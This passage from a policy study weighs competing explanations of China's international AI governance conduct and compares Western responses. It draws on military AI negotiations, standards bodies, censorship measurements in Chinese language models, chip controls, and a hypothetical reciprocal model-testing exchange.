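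China's proposed ban permits almost everything an army might buy, so none of this contradicts it. China's other promise, that weapons should stay under human control, is easier to break. A purchase order for drones that must keep attacking after losing radio contact would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Jamming is common in modern war, which gives armies, probably including China's, a strong reason to want such drones.

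Some Chinese defence experts have their own doubts about military AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found experts worried about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Their concern is more credible than a diplomat's because they were writing for colleagues rather than an international audience. These worries are a reason for more testing at home, but they do not necessarily make officers favour a treaty, since an officer who distrusts an unreliable weapon may simply want a better one.

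### Threat, strategy or an ordinary wish for weapons

The threat-and-legitimacy explanation fits the Geneva proposals well. It predicts that Chinese leaders should want credit for supporting a ban without losing useful weapons, and a ban covering only weapons that meet all five conditions gives them both. It also fits the Lima statement, which gave Xi equal standing with an American president on a question of world survival and required little of him. It fits A Coruña less well, because China turned down prestige there that seemed to require little in return, unless the army saw a threat in the declaration that outsiders have missed.

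China abstained on the 2026 resolution, although a single strategy against the United States would have given it good reason to vote in favour. Washington voted against the resolution, so China's support would have isolated the Americans and pleased most of the Global South, and the resolution bound nobody. The abstention could still fit such a strategy if the strategy depends on a stronger army, perhaps for a war over Taiwan, and Beijing would not endorse a process that might end by restricting that army. This is plausible, but it explains the vote by the army's need for weapons, which a government with no wish to revise the international order could share.

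That suggests a third explanation, that both leading powers avoid limits on capabilities they want. American conduct supports this explanation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, a month before the UN vote. In Geneva, the United States proposed taking five years to settle a negotiating mandate. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard about as flexible as China's.

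Resistance to a binding agreement extends well beyond the two leaders. South Korea, Japan and Turkey joined Britain, France and Germany in preferring a non-binding one, and several of these countries develop AI weapons. Since American allies also want to avoid binding limits, China's caution is poor evidence that it plans to overturn the order those allies support. It looks more like the Chinese army's resistance to the landmine ban.

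The third account also explains why Biden and Xi could agree on nuclear launches, since neither government wanted a machine to make that decision. But it does not explain why China abstains when the United States votes no, or why China keeps proposing a ban that would affect almost nothing. The wish for international legitimacy explains those choices better. Most likely, the army's wishes determine which limits China can accept, and Chinese diplomats then choose the most presentable position within those limits.

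The experts' mandate in Geneva runs until 2028, which gives other governments time to test this. They could propose banning any autonomous weapon that people cannot stop, whether or not it meets China's other four conditions. China already says that humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, so it would have to accept the proposal or abandon its own standard. Under the ban, the drone swarm would have to land or disarm itself whenever it lost radio contact, so the army would lose a weapon that works under jamming. If China accepted while the United States and Russia refused, the third account would be hard to defend. Even then, other governments would need a way to detect cheating, because an army could restore the banned behaviour with a software update.

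## Whether the record shows a single revisionist strategy

Beijing's caution on autonomous weapons looks much like Washington's. But people who see a single Chinese strategy usually point to what China's positions on different issues have in common.

China's central leadership sets much of the direction. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, China's first comprehensive policy on the technology, put higher international status ahead of security and economic growth among its benefits, according to China Media Project. The next year Xi told the Politburo that AI could have a "lead goose effect", a reference to the bird that the rest of a flock follows. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration released a safety framework with an expert commentary that described the framework as "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally".

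Chinese documents on AI also repeat the same ideas. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) finds sovereignty, state control and complaints about Western dominance in texts that China issued alone or with partners. Xi's 2023 initiative calls for respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws. BRICS leaders said digital sovereignty and the right to development were the key to governing AI. In a joint action plan, African governments promised China "firm support" on its core interests, having just endorsed its position on Taiwan. China Daily encourages readers to see a plan by presenting Xi's global initiatives on development, security, civilisation and governance as a sequence that began in 2021.

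Chinese companies could then carry these ideas abroad. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that their investments and contracts for digital infrastructure have totaled more than $22 billion in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry with Huawei servers and Chinese advisers may find it easiest to copy Chinese rules as well. Chinese open-weight models also reach foreign users with some of the party's political limits intact.

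The repeated language is weaker evidence of a single strategy than it looks. Chinese officials have to work within the leadership's statements, so ministries with different aims still use the same phrases. Under the threat-and-legitimacy explanation, China would also defend sovereignty in every forum, because foreign interference with information threatens the party wherever it starts. The word "sovereignty" also appeals to other governments, including India, which endorsed the BRICS statement but is not among WAICO's known signatories. The African promise is better evidence because it puts technology and Taiwan in the same bargain, but the action plan covers China's relations with Africa as a whole.

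### What three critics claim

Wong and Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, worry mainly about American companies. If a country required Chinese-style checks on training data and a public register of approved algorithms, Chinese models would already comply, but an American developer would have to build a special version, leave the market, or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes. Google faced a similar choice with its search engine, which it censored in China from 2006 and withdrew in 2010. In 2018, it dropped a plan to return after its employees protested.

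American companies could suffer this harm even if nobody in Beijing planned it, so Wong and Fedasiuk's warning could be right even if the single-strategy explanation is wrong. They also acknowledge that China's diplomacy may so far be "more performative than substantive".

*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that China wants to catch up in AI, export illiberal values and look like a responsible leader while doing so. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips and talent because it needs them "at this stage". If he is right, China's support for openness may fade once it catches up. That would be equally consistent with a long-term plan and with a government that is behind and wants help.

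Yaqiu Wang comes closest to the single-strategy explanation. She argues that China's AI diplomacy is part of a wider effort to strengthen the party's hold on power at home and expand authoritarianism abroad. Only the second aim is revisionist. A party concerned only with its own survival would want other governments to accept its right to censor, but it would not need countries such as Kenya or Brazil to censor their own citizens.

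She cites China's failure to sign the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy as evidence that its talk of inclusive governance is hollow. But China can refuse a rule for itself without spreading the opposite rule to others. To support the stronger claim, she would need evidence that other countries are adopting China's rules or its political controls.

### From a standards proposal to a rule

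A proposed international standard changes nothing until a committee accepts and publishes it and companies or governments start using it. Wong and Fedasiuk cite 505 Chinese proposals to international standards bodies in 2025 and say that Chinese organisations "attempted to lead" the development of 285 standards. China's market regulator made a stronger claim, saying that China led the writing and release of 285 standards that year, up 26.7% on 2024, according to The Star's *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026).

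Both totals cover every field, including traditional medicine and renewable energy, so they are weak evidence about AI. They also don't give a success rate, because committees usually take years to turn a proposal into a standard.

Figures for AI alone are much smaller. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share an AI committee, SC 42. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six of its published standards and were leading work on five more, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). China's share of published standards would be 13% based on the 45 listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, or 10% based on the 59 that ISO credits to the committee. Chinese experts lead two of the committee's five working groups, but the American standards body runs its secretariat.

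The titles of the Chinese-led standards cover data quality, the controllability of automated systems and how to measure a model's classification performance, and none suggests political content. A definition of "quality" data could still bring a political judgement into a technical text, so the wording of the standards matters more than their number.

Experts from Alibaba Cloud helped draft an international standard on the risks of generative AI, which is still unfinished, then used its framework for a Chinese national standard. But one of them said that the international version's technical specifications were unlikely to suit China and that the national version would change them substantially. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first. If Beijing were using this standard to export its domestic rules, the two texts should become more alike, but the drafters expected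 them to differ.

More participation has not yet given China control of the standards bodies. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) finds that China is now the most active country in ISO and the IEC, but attributes most of the increase in its activity to economic growth and innovation. It says the capture or distortion of these bodies is "yet to become apparent". Schott and Schaefer's *Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization* (2023) finds that mobile telecoms committees were significantly less likely to accept contributions from Chinese newcomers than from established foreign participants.

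Subsidies may explain part of the volume of proposals. Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, reports that Chinese authorities pay companies that lead the development of standards, and that practitioners complain that quality does not match quantity. It also reports that China had signed 90 bilateral agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions by September 2019, which is better evidence of strategy than the number of proposals. Clingendael thinks these agreements build dependence and win China votes in the international bodies, which would let it gradually reshape the system from within. This is plausible, but the agreements do not show how the countries later voted.

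### Has any country copied China's AI rules?

Wong and Fedasiuk's closest examples are in Southeast Asia. All could lead to Chinese-style rules, but none is a law that restricts what a model may say. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and it agreed with ASEAN in September 2025 to launch an AI safety network. There are also efforts to translate Chinese technical standards as a reference for ASEAN.

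None of the three critiques names another country that makes developers screen training data against a political list, as TC260-003 does in China. Wong and Fedasiuk write that American companies will be harmed "if more markets begin adopting" such rules, so their argument about exported governance is a forecast. Laos would be a good place to test it, because researchers could compare its standards with the Chinese originals to see whether Laos kept the political parts.

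### What Chinese models tell foreigners

The evidence of political control in Chinese models is much stronger. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan 60%, while no American model refused more than 3% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

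The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, whose developer released the tested version before China's 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. But Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove the rules caused the refusals.

The controls also affect answers about other countries. For CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to party messaging in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek in one in four. These rates varied little by country, whether or not the country was friendly to China. The results are rough,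 because another AI model scored the answers and the researcher reached the models through an intermediary that may alter their output.

Most tests find the party line stronger in these models' Chinese answers than in their foreign-language ones. If Beijing had designed the models to persuade foreigners, we would expect the reverse. In the CEIAS experiment, party framing dominated 24% of English answers on the ten most affected topics and 59% of Mandarin ones. When the US government tested an earlier Kimi model, its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). The most likely explanation is that companies train their models to pass a domestic test and some of that training carries over into other languages.

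Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes one exception, a test in which Alibaba's Qwen followed the leadership's priorities more closely in English than in Chinese. American models can also favor Beijing, even without a Chinese regulator. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that when researchers switched their questions from English to Chinese, the replies of GPT-4o and Claude Opus became more favourable to Beijing. Censored or official Chinese text in the training data therefore probably explains part of the difference between languages. But Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question.

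It is unclear how much of this survives when foreigners adapt the models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 passes to models distilled from it. CTGT, an American company, found that censorship did not pass to a model distilled from a newer DeepSeek system (Albergotti, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, 2026). CTGT sells distilled models and tested only one pair. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different models.

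Yaqiu Wang cites Sunflower, a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen that plays down criticism of Uganda's own government. But China Media Project found that the original Qwen models readily describe the high pay of Ugandan members of parliament as controversial. Sunflower attributes the pay to their hard work, so the deference to Uganda's politicians probably came from the people who adapted the model, not from Beijing.

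Taiwan is the clearest case of central direction. All four models in the CEIAS experiment resisted treating it as a country, and 81% of their answers about it contained significant party framing, even when the questions were about food or geography. On other topics, the models' English answers differed widely. Qwen and Zhipu's GLM inserted the party line much less often than Kimi. A plan to shape foreign opinion would presumably have produced more uniform results. Weiss and Wallace's theory fits this pattern better because it predicts the tightest control on the issue most central to the party's claim to rule.

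### Earlier campaigns on cyberspace and outer space

China has tried to change global technology rules before. In the 1990s it had to accept an American-backed system that favoured open flows of information and gave companies and civil society a say alongside governments. Basu writes that few other countries at first wanted anything like the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

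Governments now control the internet far more than they once did, but mostly for their own reasons. Basu concludes from a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy that developing countries are unlikely to adopt the two governments' vision wholesale. Still, that diplomacy had some success. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime that Russia had proposed and China had backed, despite years of Western reluctance. Western governments joined the negotiations and won human rights safeguards, so the final text was a compromise.

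The campaign on space weapons achieved less. China and Russia proposed a treaty in 2008 against placing weapons in orbit and revised it in 2014. The Strategist notes that even countries in favour of binding rules did not support the proposal. The draft had an obvious gap, because it did not ban the development or testing of ground-launched missiles like the one China used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons has a similar gap, since it would still allow the useful ones.

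The two campaigns show that China can promote a rule for years without persuading most countries, and that it does better when others already want something similar. AI could turn out differently, because China has more technology to sell or give away, including popular open-weight models, than it had for the internet in the 1990s. Neither campaign settles what China wants, because a government can pursue a revisionist plan and fail.

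### Disagreement inside China

The single-strategy explanation requires the leadership to control ministries, companies and provinces on important matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the Cyberspace Administration as the leading regulator of AI but expected its position to weaken as rules moved beyond online content. The Ministry of Science and Technology stood to gain influence from that shift. Scholars and think tanks such as CAICT also contributed ideas to the rules. A strong leader could allow this competition over who writes policy and still control the policy's aim.

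Provinces and companies sometimes ignore central priorities. Hello, a bicycle-sharing company, moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and called safety a priority, but one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians within months. China Media Project compares such cases with provincial disregard for environmental rules during earlier economic booms. It also notes that the Guangxi provincial government runs an AI network for ASEAN, which suits Guangxi's own ambitions as well as Beijing's.

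But the same article predicts that national development will take priority over safety whenever the two conflict, because the State Council wants AI in 70% of China's society and economy within two years. If so, local officials who cut corners may be following the central government's real priority, even when they go against its stated one. Scholars' disagreements are even harder to interpret. Cai and Guan advise developing countries to protect themselves against lock-in, which would hurt Huawei, but there is no sign that Beijing has adopted this advice.

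The best evidence of real bargaining is Beijing's rationing of H200 chips, which gave neither the internet companies nor the Chinese chipmakers everything they wanted.

### Selective shaping

Heng Wang, a law professor in Singapore, takes a position between the two explanations. In *China's Approach to International AI Governance* (2025), he calls China's approach "selective shaping". When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it had to adapt to rules that others had written. On AI, it can propose, or "upload", its own institutions and norms, which it does mostly in areas where it is strong. This reshapes the global order in a targeted way, though he thinks vague norms limit China's influence.

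Heng Wang accepts that China wants to change international rules, but this explanation does not require every position to serve a plan to displace the United States. If Wang is right, China should put its effort into the issues where it is strong, whereas the threat-and-legitimacy explanation predicts effort where leaders see a threat or a chance to gain prestige.

The two predictions are the same for much of the record. China promotes open-weight models and cheap infrastructure, where it is strong and can win goodwill, and proposes little on chips, where it is weak and feels threatened. China's export rules on rare earths fit selective shaping well because they build on its dominance in processing them.

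China's rules on political content fit a single revisionist strategy less well. China has more experience than almost anyone in regulating what chatbots say, so under such a strategy it should be trying to write those rules into international standards. Yet Alibaba's experts expected the national standard to differ from the international one. China's leaders may have judged that foreigners would reject the political parts, or the experts may simply have wanted a standard that their own industry could use.

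### The five tests across five arenas

The table applies the tests from the theory chapter to China's record up to late November 2026. "Both" means the evidence fits the two explanations about equally well. "Unknown" means the relevant conduct is hidden or nobody has yet tested China.

| Test | Safety summits and research | US-China talks | Hardware | Global South | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
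| Does China accept commitments that require sacrifice? | Both | Both | Unknown | Both | Both |
| Does its conduct change in private? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do its positions change with the threat? | Unknown | Both | Threat and legitimacy | Unknown | Both |
| Does it bind itself in bodies it leads? | Both | Unknown | Unknown | Both | Unknown |
| Do domestic interests pull in different directions? | Both | Unknown | Threat and legitimacy | Both | Unknown |

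China has not accepted any commitment that requires a significant sacrifice, which is consistent with a single revisionist strategy but also with ordinary caution. The United States has mostly not accepted or offered such commitments either. No government has formally offered China a reciprocal system of checks on chips, so whether it would accept one is unknown.

The hardware entry on changing threats is open to dispute. Beijing turned against the H20 chip in July 2025, just after Washington allowed its sale again. American proposals to track chips and US officials' remarks about holding back Huawei are evidence, independent of China's reaction, that the threat had changed. China's other positions did not harden at the same time, and it proposed WAICO that month. Someone who thinks China has a single strategy could answer that self-reliance was always part of it, even if that slowed progress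 in AI.

The other hardware entry is based on the companies that kept ordering American chips and renting them abroad. This undercut Beijing's aim of self-reliance and continued after officials knew about it, which a single strategy should prevent. It is still weak evidence against such a strategy, because leaders may have tolerated it while Chinese chips improved. The two hardware entries also draw on much the same events, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

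Beijing continued its AI dialogue with Washington despite the chip controls of November 2026. It may have been treating the two issues separately, or courting Trump to prevent further controls.

China's abstention on autonomous weapons fits neither explanation well. A revisionist government should have voted in favour to isolate the United States, and a government weighing legitimacy should have been tempted by the prestige of voting in favour. China may have abstained because its army wanted to keep its weapons, which would be compatible with either explanation.

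WAICO's light obligations are consistent with either caution or a revisionist strategy, because a government with either motive would avoid binding its own companies. A special veto for China would be some evidence of a single revisionist strategy.

No entry in the table favours the single-strategy explanation, but this is far from a refutation. The explanation's most distinctive predictions concern private conduct that outsiders cannot see, such as whether China sends incident notices or only collects them.

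### Fixed aims and varying tactics

The two explanations are compatible if Chinese leaders have a few fixed aims and choose their tactics issue by issue. The best-supported aims are party control over information in China, less dependence on American technology and a higher international standing. These aims would explain why the same language recurs across issues. What China stands to lose or gain on each issue would explain why it signs a text on one, abstains on another and founds an organisation for a third.

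Suppose Beijing receives a proposal for joint testing of frontier models. Officials might agree to test whether the models could help someone build biological weapons, since an attack could hurt China too and the talks would raise its international standing. They would refuse to let foreigners test the models' answers about Taiwan. Both decisions would serve the same aims, but an observer who knew of only one might read the refusal as hostility to all outside testing or the acceptance as trust.

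China could gain higher standing without displacing the United States. Xi's call for China to lead the reform of global governance is evidence of revisionist ambition in a broad sense, as Heng Wang accepts. There is less evidence that Beijing coordinates its AI positions to weaken American power. Some apparent coordination, including the party language in exported models, is probably a side effect of China's domestic rules.

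Like the other explanations, this one can be tested only if its supporters name China's aims in advance. They could predict that China will bargain over how quickly to report an accident, or over who inspects whose data centres, but will not let foreigners decide what chatbots may tell Chinese users. If Beijing gave up domestic chipmaking in return for a steady supply from Nvidia, that would show self-reliance was never a fixed aim. If it shared warnings about dangerous AI agents only with governments that backed its standards, the case for one coordinated strategy would be much stronger.

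## How Western governments should respond

Western governments have to choose a policy before anyone knows how China behaves in private, which would be the most telling evidence. They can still compare how much they would lose under each policy if they had misjudged Beijing. The United States, the European Union and Britain will not all choose the same policy, because they want different things from China and have different means of getting them.

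### What Washington, Brussels and London can offer

The US government restricts chip sales to China, talks to China about AI accidents and opposes global AI rules. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Washington wanted to "de-risk" its economic ties with China without cutting them.

This policy could change quickly, because American officials disagree about it. The Commerce Department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November chip rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that agencies were split over issuing it. Congress may want to go further. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has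 passed a bill to restrict remote access to American chips, and that some senators want Congress to review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. A president who promised Beijing chips might therefore be unable to deliver them.

The EU has officially called China a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival since 2019. Its main tool is access to its market. The EU's AI Act applies to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, and it requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. Wong and Fedasiuk complain that Apple and Meta held back AI products in Europe because of EU digital rules. Europeans lose out on those products, but the companies' decisions also suggest that foreign firms take the rules seriously. Brussels has less control over exports of chipmaking equipment, because national governments issue the licences, as the Dutch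 government does for ASML.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek advise European policymakers to look for openings for dialogue and business among the various people and institutions involved in Chinese AI. They expect China to keep turning towards developing countries, so they also recommend that Europeans study what those countries want. Their advice is not EU policy, and it predates the latest US chip controls.

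Britain has no major AI developer of its own, but its AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for CAISI in the United States, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when he hosts its leaders in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four elements he has proposed: human control, openness about risks and incidents, assessment by independent experts, and benefits for the public. China could easily accept human control and public benefit, which Xi already calls for. Independent assessment would be harder for China to accept, since it did not sign the Seoul statement that pointed towards such assessment.

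Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker, but its testers depend on American consent, so Beijing will probably doubt Britain's independence. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. The following month Britain announced that it would again test leading models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

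| | Current approach | Can offer China | Can withhold from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip controls, talks on incidents, opposition to global rules | Chip licences, tariff cuts, test results for leading models | Chips, rented computing power, access to its models |
| European Union | Binding rules for every developer in its market | Easier market access, recognition of Chinese tests | Market access, and ASML's machines if the Dutch government agrees |
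| Britain | A G20 compact, joint testing with allies | Testing expertise, a part in drafting the compact | Little except its expertise |

### Engagement issue by issue

Supporters of this policy would negotiate each danger separately, without addressing the rest of the rivalry. Bessent came close to this position in his November speech, when he told Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China but still proposed joint work on testing and incidents, The Straits Times reported. Siddiqui and colleagues point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks is the "low-hanging fruit".

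The policy assumes that Chinese leaders judge AI rules one at a time and fear at least some of the same accidents. Negotiators would focus on one narrow danger, leave chips out of the agreement and keep meeting during trade disputes. If China is instead following a single strategy across issues, it will gain prestige and information about American models and give little in return.

Supporters can reply that a government can benefit from a narrow deal with a rival it doesn't trust. Washington, for example, wanted Soviet warheads to be safe from accidents whatever Moscow intended to do with them. The West can also exchange information with China in small, equal amounts and stop if China does.

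A separate track on AI still needs people who can keep it running when the presidents fall out. Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that summits are valuable when they build enough "institutional capacity" that presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute. By that measure, having a few engineers on both sides who can call each other directly would be worth more than another summit.

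### Linkage across issues

A Western government can link issues by refusing to cooperate on AI safety until China concedes something elsewhere, or by rewarding a safety commitment with chips or tariff cuts. The case for doing so rests mainly on a claim by Feith and the House Select Committee on the CCP that China's shortage of computing power gives Washington leverage.

Linkage works only if someone in Beijing can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. China sometimes bargains this way. It has tied larger purchases of American farm goods to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In November 2025, it suspended mineral controls in return for relief from American export controls.

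Either government could reverse those concessions within weeks, so neither had to trust the other for long. Trading chips for safety promises would be riskier, because a Chinese company that trains a model on American chips keeps the model even if Beijing breaks the promise. Offering the H200 chip might not win much from Beijing anyway. Bessent says he has seen "a paucity of orders" for it from China, although Beijing's import limits are part of the reason.

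If Washington wants to make such a trade, it should offer rented computing power instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may now need American authorisation to start renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even on chips it has already installed. Washington could grant that authorisation for six months at a time and let it lapse after a breach. Beijing fears depending on American supply, so these conditions would probably make the offer less valuable to it.

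The Soviet precedent for linkage is discouraging. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration that year was less than half its 1973 level, though it recovered later in the decade.

If adding a demand to a deal makes China less likely to accept it, the demand must be worth enough to offset the lower odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing agreement is worth 10 points to Washington, and that China is 50% likely to accept it alone but only 15% likely if the deal also requires China to guarantee mineral exports. The testing agreement alone has an expected value of 5 points. The package would have to be worth about 33 points to match that, so the mineral guarantee would have to be worth about 23, more than twice as much as the testing agreement.

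If China does judge each issue separately, linkage, which makes a deal on one issue depend on progress on others, loses the West agreements it could have had. Supporters of linkage answer that separate deals let China sign whatever brings easy prestige and refuse everything else. That is a good reason to avoid giving prestige away, but it doesn't justify turning down an agreement that protects Western hospitals or power grids by itself.

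### Allies first

Some Western officials would rather agree on rules with friendly countries first and approach China later. A person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the G20 plan needed something close to a coalition of the willing, according to the Greek news site Enikos. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers, countries with influence but less than the United States or China, increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

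Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models, explore coordinated testing and staff exchanges, and work on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If the two countries' AI institutes can reproduce each other's test results, other countries will have a tested method to adopt instead of a statement of principles.

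Putting allies first assumes that China would weaken a demanding rule if it helped write it, but might join once the rule was working without China. In Kastner and colleagues' terms, the coalition would make China less indispensable and so less able to hold out for concessions. If the assumption is wrong, the West will have presented a finished text to a country that would have helped draft it. Beijing already complains about exclusive clubs and now has WAICO as an alternative.

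The best reply is that allies can begin with test methods and leave the political text open. Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. China was a G20 member then too. Excluding China from the final agreement would leave out developers who are only about half a year behind the leaders. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) accepts that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

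### Competing over rules

Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to return to the UN and the standards bodies. They argue that export controls may slow Chinese AI but do not determine who writes the rules in countries where China already sells it. They recommend looking for common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India. In practice, this means paying engineers to attend committee meetings for years, proposing text early and winning votes from countries that rarely hear from American officials.

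Supporters of this policy assume that China's influence will grow if nobody contests it, which could be true whether or not Beijing has a single strategy. If they are wrong, the main direct cost is salaries and travel. But Western delegates could do real damage if they opposed Chinese proposals by reflex. A Chinese-led standard for measuring how easily people can control an automated system, for example, might be useful to everyone. Supporters can address this risk by judging proposals on their content, regardless of which country made them. They could accept a standard on data quality but remove any clause that allows a political test.

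Western governments also disagree about what to propose instead, which is the harder problem. Wong and Fedasiuk describe European rules, like Chinese ones, as unfriendly to American companies. A US campaign against both sets of rules would turn the EU from an ally into an opponent in the same committees. Wong and Fedasiuk admit that Americans have not yet agreed on what they want other countries to do with AI.

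### Which measures survive a wrong guess

Some measures draw on several of these policies and do not require a government to know China's motive.

| Measure | If China weighs threat and legitimacy | If China follows a single strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Both countries can contain accidents sooner | The West gets some warnings, or learns that Beijing sends none |
| Shared terms for testing | Agreement on specific dangers becomes easier | Outsiders can check Chinese claims more easily |
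| Reciprocal checks on data centres | China may accept limits that apply equally | Cheating becomes harder, and a refusal reveals something |
| Skilled delegates in standards bodies | Useful Chinese proposals improve | Political clauses meet opposition |
| Easing chip controls in return for promises | China may gain a reason to cooperate | China gains capability that nobody can take back |
| Giving China a leading role in a safety body | China may do more to protect its reputation | China gains standing and owes little |
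| Refusing safety talks until China concedes elsewhere | The West loses an agreement it could have had | The West avoids rewarding a rival |

The first four measures still help if a government is wrong about why China's positions differ, but only if it designs them carefully. Badly designed checks could reveal American secrets, and incident notices could expose weak systems to a hostile government. Easing controls or refusing talks could be right, but each depends on one explanation being correct. A government that does either should keep the step small and reversible.

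### A reciprocal testing exchange in full

Washington and Beijing have not published any terms for the exchange on testing that Bessent expects, so the negotiation described here is invented.

Washington opens by asking for test results on every leading Chinese model before its release, and cares most about open-weight models. Beijing asks for the same from American developers, and also wants an end to chip controls and the removal of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence from the US Entity List.

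Washington refuses to discuss chip controls and keeps the academy on the list, but offers a licence that lets the academy exchange test materials. Beijing drops its demand on chips in return for equal status in the text. The two sides test only whether models can help with biological weapons and whether agents can break into computer networks on their own. They exclude political content by name, so that nobody can bring it back by appealing to *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

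Each government also needs an institution that can deal with its companies. CAISI would fill this role in the United States. China could use testers from CnAISDA's members, supervised by the Cyberspace Administration, which already requires companies to file models before launch, so Beijing would only have to add two tests to that procedure. The American government has less formal power over releases, but its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies take White House requests seriously.

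| Stage | What each side does | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | Agrees on terms and runs the same tests on two released models from each country | Compares both sets of results |
| Months 7 to 18 | Tests each leading model before release and seals the report | Confirms the report's date and contents after release |
| From month 19 | Lets the other side choose three models a year for a repeat test | Watches the repeat test |

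In the first stage, testers use harmless substitutes. They ask the models how to grow a safe microbe that requires some of the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one, and they let the models attack a simulated network. The Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it themselves, but Chinese testers need supervised access to a closed American model. When the results differ, the two teams have to do the tedious work of finding out whether they used different settings, gave different instructions or made a mistake, because later reports would mean little without it.

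Developers have more to hide before a model is released. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek would want the other to learn what its next model can do. A hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can solve part of this problem. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The developer's government sends the report's hash before release and the report itself 30 days afterwards. The other government then recalculates the hash. If the two match, it knows that the report existed before release and that nobody has altered it since.

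A hash cannot show that the report was honest. For an open-weight model, testers can at least calculate a second hash from the model's parameters, so anyone can confirm that the company released the version it tested. Users of a closed model cannot check this because they never see its parameters. Closed American models would therefore be harder to check than most Chinese models, which are open-weight, and Beijing could fairly ask for extra repeat tests of closed models.

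The repeat tests are the main protection against lying. Suppose China releases ten covered models in a year and falsifies one report. If the Americans choose three of the models at random to retest, they have a 30% chance of picking the one with the false report. If China falsified one report a year for three years, the chance of catching at least one would be 66%. If it falsified three of the ten reports in a single year, the chance would be 71%. These figures assume that a repeat test always exposes a false report, which is optimistic.

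Testers also need to allow for chance. If a model completed 20% of 200 hacking tasks in the original test, chance could easily explain a score of 27% in the repeat, but not one of 45%. The agreement might therefore require an investigation when scores differ by more than 15 percentage points.

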